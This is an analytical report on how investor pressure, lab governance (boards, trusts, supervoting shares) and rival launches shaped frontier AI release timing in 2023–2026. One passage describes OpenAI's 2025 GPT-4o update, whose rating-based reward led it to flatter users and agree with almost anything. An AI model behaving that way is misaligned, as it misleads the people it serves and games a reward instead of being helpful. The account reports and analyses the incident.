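Investors were openly worried in the summer of 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models and asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called this "hugely bearish" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Axios explained that investors might value labs less if the government could hold up their most valuable products.

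Besides the delay, the complaint was that American labs faced a speed limit their Chinese competitors did not, and that nobody knew what the next decision would be. Mark Pincus, who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said "it's hard to build when there's a moving target." Investors who think this way might accept a long waiting period that applied to every lab but object to a short one that officials imposed on a single company without warning. Amodei's delay in November was at least voluntary and had a provisional end date. Lotz reported that OpenAI's leaders also proposed limits on AI's capabilities later the same day, which may have made it seem less likely that Anthropic would slow down alone.

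Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reported unease among start-ups after both labs pledged to slow down, though it was not clear how the pledges would affect the companies' planned listings. A start-up that has built its product around the next model may look for another supplier if that model is late. Even investors with no view on AI safety would care about losing such customers, because it would reduce the labs' revenue.

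By November, much of investors' attention had moved to profit. Huamani wrote that shareholders now expected Anthropic to make money from a technology its leaders called dangerous. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, wrote that investors were wary of the industry's debts and its spending on data centres. On the second day of trading, Anthropic's shares fell at one point to five cents above the offer price, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The blame game has begun over Anthropic’s turbulent trading debut* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) said the listing had "failed to revive investor enthusiasm for the sector." 정 attributes the market's poor month partly to doubts about the returns on AI investment, uncertainty over Nvidia's management and a possible rise in interest rates.

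Besides discouraging expensive training runs, impatience for profit could lead a lab to launch a finished model sooner. Anthropic's prospectus had warned that safety measures might slow the company's progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue. Investors who minded most could have stayed away, so those who bought the shares may be more tolerant of delay than investors in general.

### Delay or falling behind?

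Waiting costs a company something even if it never loses a customer, because its profits arrive later. Suppose the six-week delay pushed back every dollar Anthropic would ever earn by six weeks. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the company's value would fall by

1 − 1.10^(−6/52) ≈ 1.1%.

Anthropic was worth $1.23 trillion before the announcement, so that is about $13 billion. If the delay instead let rivals permanently take a tenth of its future profits, the loss would be about $123 billion. Investors who understand this should worry much more about Anthropic losing profits to rivals for good than about the delay itself.

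A loss of 1.1% would also be almost impossible to detect in the share price. If Anthropic's abnormal return typically differs from zero by 8%, which is plausible for a new share that had just had two such days, it would take about 200 similar announcements to distinguish an average effect of 1.1% from chance. If the shares became less volatile and that figure fell to 3%, it would still take about 30. The shares could therefore have risen in November even if investors disliked the delay, provided they liked something else more.

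Investors' reactions fit a fear of falling behind somewhat better than a dislike of delay. The investors who complained in the summer were concerned about one-sided restrictions, and Alphabet's shares fell in 2023 a day after a rival's launch. If investors penalized Anthropic in November, the effect was too small to outweigh the other news. But Bard was both late and faulty, so it is unclear which problem investors reacted to, and their comments to reporters are weaker evidence than how they invest.

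A more informative case would be an unexpected delay, on a day with little other market news, at a lab whose main rivals also had listed shares. If investors expected customers to switch, the delayed lab's shares should fall and its rivals' should rise. If several labs announced the same delay together and their shares barely moved, that would suggest investors can tolerate a delay as long as no lab gets ahead.

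## Who holds the power to decide, according to charters, filings and court records

A falling share price changes a lab's plans only if someone with authority responds to it. In a US company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive normally sets training and release dates. Shareholders who dislike a slowdown can sell their shares, but to stop it they would have to replace the directors. At the five main American labs, outside shareholders do not have enough votes to do that.

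| Lab | Who can order a slowdown | Who can remove that person |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Its own leaders, unless Alphabet's management overrules them | Alphabet's management and board; two founders hold just over half the votes that elect the board |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody without his consent |
| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk | Nobody without his consent |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman or the board; a safety committee can also halt a release | The board, which a nonprofit foundation appoints |
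| Anthropic | Dario Amodei or the board | The board; a trust elects most of it and the founders elect the rest |

### Founders with most of the votes

Alphabet has three classes of shares, which carry ten votes, one vote and no votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, own most of the ten-vote shares and together have slightly more than half of all votes. Google DeepMind is a division of the company, so its leaders can slow their own work only as long as Alphabet lets them. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would give them more independence, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down.

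Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chair, and he holds about 60% of its votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* cites him as a founder whose extra votes protect him from shareholder pressure. Musk has a similar position at SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. xAI was once a benefit corporation, as Anthropic is, but CNBC found that it had given up that status by May 2024.

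Investors therefore cannot use their votes to force Zuckerberg or Musk to move faster, though they may have some influence through the share price. No one inside either company could lawfully stop him from delaying a model's training by six months or from speeding it up.

### OpenAI's foundation and its decision not to list

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a business to raise money. In October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation has control despite its smaller stake because its special shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.

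The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, whose chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. Under the agreement with Delaware, the committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's safety framework would allow it. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. No other frontier lab has accepted an equally explicit rule from a regulator.

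The committee's power has two weaknesses. First, it is clearest over release, but a lab can use a finished model to build the next one without releasing it. Second, when the agreement took effect, the foundation and the company had almost the same directors, including Altman. If the committee blocked a launch, the people with power over it would be largely the same people who ran the company that wanted to launch.

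OpenAI had filed papers for a stock market listing in 2026, but in September Altman told Fortune that going public now would be "ill-advised", citing the safety work it still had to do. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reported that this put the listing off until at least 2027. A listing would have added quarterly results, a daily share price and many new owners who might complain about a delay, but it would not by itself have ended the foundation's right to choose the board.

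A listing could also have put the 2025 agreement at risk. A critic told Fortune (2026) in June that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement, should its structure make it hard to list at a reasonable price. By staying private, OpenAI avoids finding out what public investors would pay for a company whose safety committee can stop a launch. But it still has to satisfy private investors, who may have much the same concerns about a late model.

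### Anthropic before its listing

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to keep some power away from people who would profit from the company. The trustees have no financial stake. They hold a special class of stock, Class T, which lets them elect directors. The number they could elect grew over time to a majority of the board. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) presents the trust as an addition to the ordinary public benefit corporation.

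By October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of the four had been empty since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors whom the trust had elected and three whom shareholders had elected, two of them Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. As chief executive, Amodei has the deciding vote in a tie, so he would have won if the board had split along those lines over a training run.

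The trust also cannot order a slowdown. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic's S-1, the filing that contains its prospectus, denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who thought a model too dangerous to train would have to persuade the directors or replace them with others who agreed. The company must notify the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, so the trustees have some time to object, but replacing a board takes longer than starting a training run.

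### Anthropic after its listing

The listing of November 19, 2026, which raised $81 billion, gave the seven co-founders a second kind of control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and on the directors the trust does not elect. A company that the co-founders run together owns this share. Ordinary shares carry the other 49.9%, however many the public buys, so the co-founders could defeat a motion to censure Amodei for delaying a model even if every public shareholder supported it.

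Anthropic's founders can use the share only if most of them agree. Otherwise, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Amazon and Google, which invested in Anthropic and also supply its computing power, hold mostly non-voting shares.

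These rules protect the founders from being outvoted, but the share price still affects their wealth. Each owns about 240 million shares, which were worth about $22 billion just before the company announced its training delay on November 30. If a six-week delay simply postpones profits, it would lower the company's value by 1.1%, which costs each founder about $240 million. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would cut the loss on what they keep to less than $50 million. A loss of that size is unlikely to change the mind of a founder who would still have several billion dollars, though founders might also care about how much they can give away.

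The trust could in principle remove Amodei through the directors it elects, but its position is not secure. Before the listing, AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. In June, Fortune described this as a power held by a large majority of investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new arrangement as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders have their own class of stock, Class E, which carries votes on a few protected matters and no financial rights. This gives Anthropic's staff a formal say in who governs the company, which is rare.

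Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Although Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, the four trustees in office at the time of the filing came from global health, national security policy, central banking and physics. They may well be good judges of a chief executive's honesty, but they would probably depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model was safe to train.

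The head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, both Anthropic directors, form a safety and risk committee. Anthropic's "controlled" status under Nasdaq's rules exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, so an executive whom the board supervises helps choose its members.

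Neither Anthropic's legal form nor OpenAI's obliges anyone to slow down. Delaware law lets the directors decide how to balance profit and public purpose. It protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve, so it could protect either a six-week delay or an immediate launch. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so a member of the public who feared a catastrophe would have no claim under this law. In a listed company, shareholders need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue.

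### What Anthropic told its investors

In Anthropic's filing, 93 of the 335 pages cover risks to investors, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 pages for its risks. Anthropic warns that its models may develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that AI's contribution to its research could take progress beyond its ability to evaluate new models.

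These risk warnings are weaker evidence of the company's intentions than they seem. Shareholders can sue a company for omitting a serious risk from its filing but rarely for exaggerating one, so lawyers list every risk they can think of. The warning that safety measures might reduce revenue does make it harder for shareholders to claim later that Anthropic hid the cost of going slowly.

In explaining how it will make money, Anthropic says its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Mowshowitz found that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it got AI to improve AI, and that it would pace development only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic delayed a training run for six weeks on its own, so its position on pacing was less firm than it sounded.

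The company did not urgently need its new shareholders' cash. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion. But it had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, and some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Even if the company had received all $81 billion from the listing, its cash would have covered only about a quarter of that commitment.

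An amended filing on November 2 put third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion, according to CNBC figures quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). At that rate, the computing commitments equal almost twelve years of revenue. They make sense only if sales grow much larger, and sales depend on new models. No one owed those payments has a vote on Anthropic's board, and the founders' 50.1% does not reduce what Anthropic owes. A supplier's contract may therefore limit how long Anthropic can delay new models more than any shareholder does.

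Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told CNBC in September that investors would not necessarily mind the calls for a slowdown, because the labs were not saying they would stop buying computing power or training models. Anthropic, for one, had signed computing deals worth $517 billion in the eleven months to August.

### The five days in November 2023

OpenAI provided the clearest test of whether a board with the power to dismiss a chief executive can use it. In November 2023 its nonprofit board had six members and full legal control of the company. Investors had no board seats, and OpenAI had warned them in writing to think of their money as something like a donation.

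On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and outside directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his position as board chair and resigned that day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

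Investors immediately pressed for Altman's return, and some looked into suing. The board held out over the weekend and on Sunday night hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Two months earlier, Shear had publicly suggested slowing AI development from a speed of ten to a one or two. Within hours of his hiring, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group.

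On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who wanted one. Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to take Altman back. D'Angelo stayed as a director, and the other three who had voted against Altman left the board. Microsoft later received a non-voting seat, which it gave up in 2024.

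The staff also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value that spring. Without Altman, the sale might have fallen through. Many employees were also loyal to him, or angry at a board that would not explain itself. The letter doesn't show how much each motive mattered, or how much influence the staff had apart from the investors. Microsoft's offer made it safe for employees to threaten to leave, and they could have lost the money from Thrive's offer if they stayed at a company without Altman.

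The board had legal authority throughout. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to review the events, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion. The directors gave in because controlling the AI lab would give the nonprofit little power if the staff left.

WilmerHale found that Altman's dismissal followed a loss of trust and did not arise from concern about product safety or the speed of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that review, and its new board had reasons to want the matter closed. Shear had no such reason, and he also said at the time that the directors had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety. The crisis was therefore not a vote on the pace of AI, although people often describe it as one, and it did not show whether the staff would have revolted against a slowdown. If Altman had ordered a slowdown and a board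 had dismissed him for it, the same 700 people might have defended him.

### Evidence from Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024 over its change from a charity to a business. He owns a competing lab, and both sides chose documents that helped their case, but several of the people involved testified under oath.

Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had thought for at least a year about removing Altman, and had waited until Altman's allies no longer had a majority on the board. He had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever admitted that he had not checked some of the stories with the people in them. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way, and the directors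 had apparently thought much less about the other 770 people at the company than about whether they had the votes on the board.

He also described a call that weekend in which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman. By his account, Toner replied that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. That was a defensible reading of the board's legal duties, since the nonprofit owed its loyalty to humanity and not to the business. The board also briefly discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, giving a competitor the control that the board had meant to restore to itself.

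The evidence suggests that executives decided on launches and the board found out later. Toner has said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter. *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, describes a disagreement over GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in 2023. Altman told Murati that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go before the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. When she asked the company's top lawyer, he did not know where Altman had got that idea. These accounts come largely from people who wanted Altman removed, and they concern only a few launches. If they are right, the board had complete authority over release dates but could not use it, because nobody told the directors that a launch was planned.

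Older emails in the case show that rivalry shaped the company before it had investors or products. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first. In 2017 the founders fell out over control of the company. Sutskever and Brockman worried that Musk's terms could give him sole power over an extremely capable AI, which they had hoped to prevent Google from having. No shareholder was pushing the founders to hurry yet, which is some evidence that founders can start a race by themselves.

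### Rules that the labs can rewrite

Legally, a safety framework is closer to a company policy than to a binding limit on the chief executive and everyone else in the company. Whoever has the authority to adopt it can usually change it. Under Anthropic's 2024 version, the chief executive and a designated safety officer proposed changes, and the board could approve them after consulting the trust, without needing its consent.

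Several frameworks also allow a lab to lower its standards because of what rivals do. Under a footnote in the 2024 version of Anthropic's framework, the company might relax its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. It would have to admit the danger publicly and press the US government to act. In February 2025, Google DeepMind made adoption of its own protocols depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

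In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

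In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider delaying development if it judged that it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. A lab in second place would not have to consider a delay, and labs often disagree about who is first.

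These clauses resemble the conditional restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models. A lab that would relax its rules if a rival did so first gives the rival a reason not to. But under the frameworks, the lab that wants to relax its rules is also the one that judges its rival's safeguards, often from outside and during a race. A clause in OpenAI's 2018 charter works in the opposite direction, committing OpenAI to stop competing with another careful project and help it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter names no one outside OpenAI to decide whether this condition has been met.

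In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached "critical", the highest danger level in its framework. By then it was again rewriting that framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. A rule written before anyone had built such a model may well need correcting. But OpenAI was changing its definition of an unacceptable risk when one of its own models might have met it, and the people who would approve the new text were also responsible for planning a launch.

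California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, makes such changes harder to hide. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and publish any material change within 30 days, along with the reasons for it. The law still allows a company to weaken its rules and to cite a competitor's behaviour as the reason.

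## Case reports of launches made under competitive pressure

Executives who can rewrite a lab's rules can also launch a model before some employees think it is ready. Journalists, litigants and the labs themselves have described a few launches in enough detail to show what a rival had just done, who made the decision, what testing the lab cut or kept, and what followed. Much of the detail comes from unnamed employees, who may have lost an argument about the launch.

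### ChatGPT and Bard

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and planned to release it early the next year. In mid-November its executives told staff to release a chatbot within weeks, using an older model, because they worried a rival would release one first. The New York Times reported this in February 2023, and The Atlantic later named the rival as Anthropic, which OpenAI's leaders had heard was building a chatbot. Both publications relied on unnamed staff.

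Anthropic did have a chatbot but, by its own account, had held it back that summer, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI was therefore hurrying to beat a launch that its rival had chosen not to make. This problem also arises in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where restraint that a competitor cannot see does not slow the competitor down.

The hurry to launch ChatGPT did not obviously reduce testing by much. Developers had already been using closely related models for months, and OpenAI held GPT-4 back for more work until March 2023. ChatGPT launched on November 30, 2022, and had a million users within five days, far more than the staff had expected. Neither publication attributed the decision to launch to investors.

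Google's management responded to ChatGPT by declaring a "code red" in December 2022. A company presentation that The New York Times saw in January described a "green lane" for faster reviews of whether new products were fair and ethical. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023. The next month Bloomberg, citing internal documents and 18 current and former employees, reported that testers had called Bard a "pathological liar". It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's reviews, had overruled her own team's finding that Bard was not ready. Gennai said on the record that she had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who chose a limited, experimental launch. In both accounts, reviewers raised risks and people senior to them went ahead with the launch.

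The code red came about seven weeks before Alphabet's shares fell over Bard's mistake. Google's managers were already rushing before investors reacted, although the fall is unlikely to have eased the pressure on them.

### GPT-4o, twice

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could talk as well as write, on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the Washington Post, citing unnamed employees, reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests in its new safety framework into a single week and had sent invitations to the launch party before anyone knew the results. A member of the testing team, also unnamed, acknowledged that this was not the best way to do it but said the team had completed the tests. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners.

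The Wall Street Journal added in September that executives had wanted to get ahead of Google and that safety staff had worked 20-hour days with no time to check their results. Its unnamed sources also said that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's standards allowed. OpenAI's published assessment rated the persuasion risk "medium", which was within the company's limit for release. It is therefore disputed whether the launch broke a rule, but much less disputed that OpenAI set the launch date first and had to fit the tests into the time left.

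In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that Altman moved the launch to an earlier date to beat Google. The complaint presents only one side's case. An internal schedule showing the change would be strong evidence that a competitor's plans can change a launch date.

Customers, rather than a rival, pushed OpenAI towards a bad release in a later update to GPT-4o. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a version that flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. It began withdrawing the update three days later, and on May 2 it published an account of what had gone wrong. The automated tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that measured flattery, and it went ahead because of the users'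 response despite the testers' concerns.

Training was part of the cause. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The New York Times later reported that users of the flattering version had been more likely to return the next day. OpenAI promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even when its metrics looked good. OpenAI's account is fairly credible because a company has little reason to invent such an admission, but it did not say who had made the decision.

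### The code red of December 2025

On December 1, 2025, Altman told staff in a memo that OpenAI was in a "code red". Google had released its Gemini 3 model less than two weeks earlier, to strong reviews. Altman postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health assistants, and reassigned people to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo.

The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that some employees had asked for more time to improve the model and that executives had gone ahead anyway. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came that week, since the model had been in development for many months. Both accounts can be true, because executives can decide within ten days whether to give staff more time on a model that took months to build. The employees in the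 Journal's account wanted a better product, which is different from wanting more safety tests.

Altman later told CNBC that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI less than he had feared. Similarly, the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey greatly overestimated what they would lose by coming second.

### September 2026

The autumn of 2026 is harder to interpret because the labs launched models, prepared listings and called for a slower pace within the same few weeks.

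| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1 and 8 | Anthropic, then OpenAI, files confidentially for a listing |
| September 1 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for a slower pace; Altman rules out a listing in 2026 |
| September 18 | Reuters reports that Anthropic is considering a new model |
| September 22 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI releases two cheaper GPT-6 models |
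| November 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 |
| November 19 | Anthropic's shares begin trading |

Fable 5.1 and Astra came out two days apart, too close together for either lab to have trained or tested a model in response to the other. Each lab could have chosen its release day with the other in mind, but the only planned release OpenAI is known to have adjusted was Astra's, which it had slowed in August because of safety tests. The newsletter *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) listed new models from Meta and Google in the same week.

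Astra sold well. According to *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a September 18 Reuters story in The Straits Times, Astra accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. The previous week, OpenRouter's users had spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.

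Three unnamed people told Reuters that Anthropic was considering a new model before its own listing to counter OpenAI's momentum. One said the company was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. The sources did not name the model, give a launch date or say who would decide, and none said that Anthropic had changed a launch date. Anthropic declined to comment, but US rules limit what a company may say while it prepares a listing, so we can infer little from its silence. The sources may also have had an interest in making Anthropic look competitive before it listed.

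Four days later Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which was probably the model Reuters had heard about, though Anthropic has not confirmed this. The day before the launch, the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *Opus 5.5跨级偷袭！直扑GPT-6* (2026) reported developers' leaks claiming that Opus 5.5 was already in private testing and might come out that Tuesday at $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) The leaks were right about both the day and the price, though such leaks are usually weak evidence. If they were also right about the private testing, Anthropic had a nearly finished product when Reuters' sources were talking, and competition could have affected only the last step.

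*Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to Opus 5.5 by releasing its two cheaper models the same day. According to leaks, one of them, GPT-6 Sol, was in limited testing before Opus 5.5 appeared. OpenAI may have chosen the date to draw attention away from Anthropic, but it must have built the models for other reasons.

*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as Anthropic's first release since the company called for pacing. METR and another outside group, Frontier Design, tested it before launch. Anthropic kept its own tests and extended them to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. It reported the best results of any model so far on its automated test of behaviour. The announcement doesn't give the number of days allowed for testing, so it doesn't show whether the testers had enough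 time.

### Was Fable 5.2 brought forward?

Fable 5.2 came out ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading, around when a company going public presents itself to investors. The timing fits the theory that Anthropic wanted a new flagship model to show them. Hsiao (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly weighs a new model, outside safety auditors*, wrote that the company had to convince investors that it was competitive and everyone else that it would go slower than it could.

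But the leaks of September 21 also mentioned Fable 5.2, which was already in preparation seven weeks before its release. If Anthropic was trying to release it before the listing, it was not rushing much. Reuters had earlier reported that the company would begin marketing its shares in mid-October at the earliest, and a model meant for that date would have been almost four weeks late. The listing date then changed. Anthropic may have timed the model to the listing, or it may have timed the listing to the midterm elections and released the model on its own schedule.

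The gaps between Fable releases are weak evidence of competitive pressure. Fable 5 came out on June 9, Fable 5.1 followed 84 days later, and Fable 5.2 came 69 days after that. The 15-day difference could have many causes. Neither Anthropic nor Reuters' sources have given an original date for Fable 5.2, and without one there is no evidence that the company moved the launch.

### What customers were doing

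Comparing 13% with 8% makes Anthropic look worse off than it was, because the comparison covers only two models and Anthropic earned most of its money from models other than Fable. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, relayed July figures from Ramp showing that the older Opus 4.8 alone accounted for 28% of business spending on Anthropic's models. He thought Fable's price had made it less popular. Ramp's economist had also found, in *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, that businesses were slow to adopt Fable 5, well before Astra existed as an alternative.

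Ramp also counts how many American businesses on its platform pay each lab anything. The figures below come from its monthly reports. The July figure for OpenAI and the September figures for both labs are calculated from the changes Ramp reported for the following month.

| Share of businesses paying | July | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 43.5% | 43.8% | 43.7% | 44.8% |
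| OpenAI | 39.7% | 39.8% | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| Anthropic's lead, in points | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

OpenAI gained in the month Astra launched, and Anthropic gained in the first full month of Opus 5.5. This is consistent with launches attracting customers, but the changes are around one percentage point, too small to indicate a mass departure from Anthropic, and Ramp revises its data.

It could still hide a lot of switching. In October, Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that 56.8% of businesses paid for some AI. If 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, the share paying both was at least

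44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6%,

or half of all the businesses that paid for AI. A business with both accounts can move most of its work from one lab to the other in an afternoon and still count as a customer of each. Spending is a better sign of such moves, and in October it grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. Even that comparison is imperfect, since a customer who moved from Fable to the cheaper Opus 5.5 would spend less without leaving.

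Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the two labs' revenue. Most of them are similar companies in technology, finance and technical services, so they may well react to a new model in the same way. An Anthropic executive who saw a few of these accounts shift towards Astra would have had good reason to worry, whatever the monthly averages showed. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, was already planning to use Anthropic's models less, according to Reuters' sources. But Meta was replacing them with its own, and an earlier launch might not have prevented that.

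Many customers were asking for lower prices more than for stronger models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* describes companies that set a cheaper model as the default for their staff. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from an August peak of 53% to 45%, and the average price of a million tokens fell 41% between March and early September. The heaviest spenders cut their monthly AI spending per employee by 9.7% in August, though holidays may explain some of that. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) links the July peak in their spending to a stall in Anthropic's dollar growth. Astra came out after most of that quarter was over, so it cannot fully explain the stall.

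Opus 5.5 fits this demand. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reported that it matched or beat Fable 5.1 on most tests, while Fable 5.1 cost two and a half times as much per token. Anthropic had cut the token price by 20% from Opus 5 and estimated that typical jobs would cost 40% less, partly because the model used fewer tokens. Competition for customers like these can bring a release forward without making the best models more capable. It may also shift research towards efficiency, although a lab can use the computing power it saves to train the next model.

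### Did investors force the launches?

Many commentators saw a link between the labs' model launches and their plans to go public. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* argued in June that both labs had warned about the speed of AI while launching their strongest models and filing to go public, and that a listing would add pressure to grow every quarter. The timing did coincide, but launches and listings were both so frequent in 2026 that some were bound to fall close together.

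On September 12, OpenAI gave up its plan to list that year, but it released two more models ten days later. This is only weak evidence that the listing wasn't driving its launches, because ten days is too short a time to cancel a nearly finished product. Google and Meta make a better comparison, because they have been listed for many years and their founders cannot be outvoted. They launched models in the first week of September, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Four companies with very different shareholders behaved in much the same way, so a forthcoming listing is not necessary for a crowded launch calendar.

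Some investors who were considering buying Anthropic's shares told Reuters that Astra had made them reconsider the company's position as the leading supplier to businesses. Others saw no serious threat, because large companies are slow to change suppliers and the lead in AI changes often. Rising interest rates had made investors keener on early profits, and people familiar with Anthropic's thinking said the company was discussing how to balance spending on new models against profitability. Investors who want early profits might welcome the release of a finished model but prefer a smaller budget for the next one.

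Investors' worries in September were also largely about customers. They looked at figures from Ramp and OpenRouter to see who was buying. Anthropic's managers had the same information, probably sooner, and would have cared about losing customers even without a listing, although the listing made such losses more damaging at that moment.

Willison relayed a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen by 35% in part of the third quarter, to more than $40 billion, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6 in July. If the launch caused the whole increase, it was worth about $10 billion a year, and each week of delay would have cost about $200 million in sales, or half a percent of OpenAI's annual revenue. OpenAI could easily give up that much for a week of tests, unless customers who left during that week didn't come back.

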